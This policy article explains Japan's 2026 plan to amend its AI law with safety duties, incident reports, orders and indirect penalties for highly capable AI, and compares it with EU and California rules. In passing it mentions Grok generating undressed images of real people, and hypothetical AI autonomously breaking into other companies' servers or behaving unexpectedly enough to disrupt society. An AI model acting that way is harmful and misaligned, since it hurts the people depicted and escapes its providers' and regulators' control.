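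OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already announced on 3 October that rights holders would get finer control over the use of their characters, closer to an opt-in system. American film studios were complaining too, so little of the change can be attributed to the Japanese request. Even after that announcement, a Japanese anti-piracy group, the Content Overseas Distribution Association, asked OpenAI in late October to stop training on its members' works without permission.

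The second dispute was about Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. In early January 2026, users were getting it to undress people, including children, in photographs. On 16 January, Kimi Onoda, by then the minister for AI, announced that the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve its safeguards, and warned that the government would consider every option if X did not.

The Grok inquiry fits Article 16 well, since the images infringed the rights of real people. Officials may not have formally relied on the article, and they didn't need to, because a ministry can send a company questions without citing any statute. Shortly before Onoda spoke, X had said that Grok's account would stop editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then Britain's regulator had opened an investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot. Those governments could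 threaten X with stronger measures than Japan could.

### Companies that did not cooperate

According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), the working group wrote in an outline dated 18 November 2026 that the government had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. The group did not name these businesses or describe the investigations, so it is unclear whether OpenAI or X was among them. It also did not say how many there were, and most businesses may well have cooperated. The study group behind the Act had expected that a statutory duty would discipline businesses even without penalties, but for some it evidently did not.

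Members of the working group had discussed the article at their first meeting, on 28 October. One thought that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places and not in others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Another pointed out that Article 16 presupposes an infringement and asked whether the government could demand reports when people only feared one.

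The documents the government issued under the Act did little to make businesses cooperate. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) reports that the December 2025 guidelines do not define "appropriateness" and encourage each business to take voluntary measures that suit its circumstances. Because the guidelines are so flexible, it is hard to show that a company is ignoring them.

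The government also gave businesses little time to comment on the measures it was asking them to cooperate with. In June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy complained that the consultation on the second national AI plan (the Basic Plan) had lasted less than a week. The federation wanted about a month, and said it had made a similar complaint about the guidelines. This gives some support to critics who say the government is overreaching, because officials were expanding the set of measures covered by Article 7 with little outside scrutiny.

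The code on generative AI and intellectual property has also advanced. On 18 August 2026, a government panel broadly approved a draft that urges companies to disclose their training data and how they collect it, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* (2026). The word "Require" in the headline is too strong, since the draft only urges disclosure.

### Why the government changed course

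The LDP acted before the government did. Its AI panel called for a study of penalties in April 2026, and the party published *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) a month later. One section of the paper proposes a shift from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust". The party wanted to combine soft law with binding law so the state could respond flexibly to new risks, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026).

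On 14 July the cabinet adopted the second Basic Plan, which committed the government to an "active and constant" review of the Act but not to adding penalties. The proposal for penalties came in the autumn, as part of a programme to increase AI use in Japan. On 1 October Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that using high-performance AI across society was indispensable to growth, and gave ministers until the end of the year to produce principles for regulatory reform, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

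The Yomiuri newspaper reported three weeks later that the government was considering fines for businesses that neglected precautions against cyberattacks or ignored official inquiries and corrective orders. Ministers planned in the same package to let AI do some work that the law reserves for lawyers and tax accountants, according to the Korean site iNews24's *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (2026), which cited the Yomiuri. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the working group's first meeting that debating only whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough.

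The working group has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. The government set it up because of growing fears that highly capable AI could put lives at risk, either because people misuse it or because it behaves unexpectedly. In its outline, the group wrote that concern about such harm had risen since the start of 2026. It also noted that the European Union and California already impose duties on AI developers.

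Members of the group observed that Japan's industry-specific laws regulate AI close to the point of use and do not cover the stage when a company develops and tests a model. The 2025 study group had itself found no statute covering the loss of control over a human-level AI, so the new plan does not quite contradict the old argument that existing laws were enough. The plan also resembles the risk-based regulation that both Diet committees had asked the government to consider.

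Companies' refusals to answer under Article 16 are a separate reason to change the law, but they justify only a more modest change, a duty to answer. Justifying a duty to make models safe also requires the argument about catastrophic risk.

### From a safety duty to a penalty

The working group's staff presented a first draft on 11 November, with a safety duty, reports to the state, recommendations and binding orders. A week later the group divided the reports into two kinds and gave a larger role to the AI Safety Institute, a public body that evaluates AI models. On 27 November the group discussed the outline of a draft bill. A Jiji Press dispatch, which Tuoi Tre News carried as *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), and a Kyodo report, which the Chinese site IT之家 summarized in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), describe much the same sequence:

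1. A provider of highly capable AI must take safety measures. Its AI has to refuse to explain how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, for instance, and the provider has to prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers on its own.
2. The provider must report serious incidents to the government. Under the outline of 18 November, officials could also demand reports themselves.
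3. If the government considers the safety measures inadequate, it recommends improvements.
4. If the provider ignores the recommendation, the government orders it to comply.
5. If the provider disobeys the order, the government can have it punished.

The working group calls these "indirect" penalties. It rejected direct punishment for what a company does, or fails to do, in developing or using AI. If a chatbot gave a user instructions for attacking a power company's network, the provider could be penalized under the amended Act for hiding the incident or disobeying an order to repair its filter, but not merely because the filter failed. This is milder than the plan the Yomiuri described in October, under which a company could be fined simply for neglecting precautions.

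The 18 November outline was unclear about when penalties would apply. In one passage the group proposed penalties for ignoring a recommendation, but its list of provisions mentioned only breaches of orders and reporting duties. Kyodo later reported that an order would come between the recommendation and the penalty. Businesses may normally refuse a recommendation. If an order had to come before any penalty, they could still refuse without committing an offence, and the order would be a binding decision they could challenge in court.

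The power to demand reports would address the problem of the unanswered questionnaire most directly, because the companies it covers could be punished for not responding. The working group considered it indispensable for the government to gather information quickly when serious harm had occurred or might occur. Including harm that might occur would also settle the doubt about feared harm under Article 16.

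### Which AI and which companies?

In their first draft, officials saw a strong need for binding law only where an AI system exceeds a certain level of performance and the risk is one of a few specified kinds. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with everything else.

The specified risks are misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. The group considered it inappropriate for one law to cover every risk from AI. X could therefore be subject to the new duties if Grok is capable enough, but those duties would concern cyberattacks and weapons. If Grok undressed people in photographs again, officials would again have to rely on Article 16 and the criminal law. They would also have to rely on these if a video generator copied anime characters, even though the LDP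 panel had wanted firmer action on repeated copyright infringement.

The plan covers a provider only if its AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing grave harm. The working group has not chosen how to measure this. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, while California's threshold is 10^26. One member objected that the computing power needed for a given ability will fall, so Japan should also test what models can do. This is a good objection, because a threshold based on computing power alone would gradually miss dangerous models. However, a company can calculate the number of operations before it trains a model, when it can't yet be sure how the model will perform on tests.

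The AI must also have a certain number of users in Japan. The group wanted companies to be able to tell that they have legal duties in Japan, and concluded that foreign services that meet this test should "naturally" be covered. The test is fair to companies but a poor guide to danger, because a single attacker can use a model that hardly anyone else in Japan has heard of.

The plan would not penalize people and businesses that only use AI. The group was also reluctant to impose the full duties on companies that build another developer's AI into their own products. A restaurant with a chatbot on its booking page is an AI business under Article 7, but it would almost certainly have no new duties.

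### How heavy would the penalties be?

*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), on the technology site Paktechstan, reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also reported that officials could inspect the premises of companies with inadequate safeguards, punish false reports, and name companies that ignored recommendations or orders. The Jiji and Kyodo accounts of the outline contain none of these details, and the working group's paper of 18 November gave neither the type of penalty nor a maximum, so the figures are provisional.

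Penalties are plausible. Under Japan's personal information law, someone who disobeys an order from the Personal Information Protection Commission already faces up to a year in prison, and the company faces a fine of up to 100 million yen. That law also moves from recommendation to order to penalty, so officials may have copied it.

| | Japan's plan | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Highly capable AI with a certain number of users in Japan; no numerical threshold yet | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
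| Conduct punished | Disobeying an order or breaching a reporting duty | Breaching the Act's duties, or refusing information or access | Breaching the state's rules for developers |
| Maximum financial penalty | 100 million yen, as Faisal reported | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million |

The EU's percentage-based maximum exceeds its fixed €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For a developer with $50 billion in global turnover, the EU maximum would be $1.5 billion, about 2,400 times the reported Japanese maximum. Even the fixed €15 million is more than 20 times the Japanese figure, which would be much closer to California's maximum.

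A fine of 100 million yen would hardly trouble a large AI developer, and might cost less than delaying a product by a day. The threat of prison could matter more to a manager in Tokyo, but would do little to deter people who never go to Japan. Being publicly named would probably worry companies that sell to banks and ministries. If the amended Act provides for naming, the government will no longer need to rely on the phrase "other necessary measures" to do it, and companies will know in advance what they can be named for.

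### What companies and panel members objected to

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office did not publish the submissions from Sakana AI and OpenAI. Among the others, Anthropic's Japanese arm was the most favourable to binding rules. It said developers' voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules and government oversight for the most advanced models, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy several countries, and its Hiroshima AI Process reports to count towards any legal duty.

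Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a company releases a model. It wanted incident reports only for cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. Under the working group's plan, the government could also seek information about harm that might occur. Google's narrower rule would spare companies from reporting false alarms, but officials would often learn of a danger too late to prevent it.

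SB Intuitions, an AI developer in the SoftBank group, asked officials to request only what they needed and to protect trade secrets. It also warned that if the rules did not work against providers abroad, the burden would fall on companies that take precautions in Japan. Some working group members had made the same point. Others feared that companies would become overcautious if they could not tell whether the law covered them.

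The group accepted much of this. It promised to align the rules with those of other countries, take account of trade secrets, avoid duplicate reports and make the criteria clear. These are only intentions so far, and the Diet committees' similar requests in 2025 never became part of the Act.

The group has said less about how it would enforce an order abroad. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part in the hearing, and officials know whom to contact at those companies. But a developer with no staff or assets in Japan could ignore a binding order much as it can now ignore a questionnaire, unless another government helped. Orders would be even harder to enforce for openly released models, because anyone can download and run them. One member asked what the state should do when nobody knows who developed the model.

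Some members thought the law might need to be tougher. They raised the possibility of emergency orders when public safety is at stake, and of punishing some conduct without an order first. The plan's slow sequence suits a company that is negotiating over its filters, but it would work much less well against an attack already under way, unless the bill lets officials skip the recommendation.

### The timetable for a bill

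The government intended to publish its overall plan by the end of 2026, according to an earlier Kyodo report that IT之家 summarized in *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026). Jiji reported that officials wanted to complete the bill early and send it to the Diet, but gave no date. Faisal expected the government to submit it in the ordinary session of 2027, which normally opens in January. A third Basic Plan is due around June 2027. Officials still have to set the thresholds for performance and number of users, which will determine how many companies the penalties can cover.
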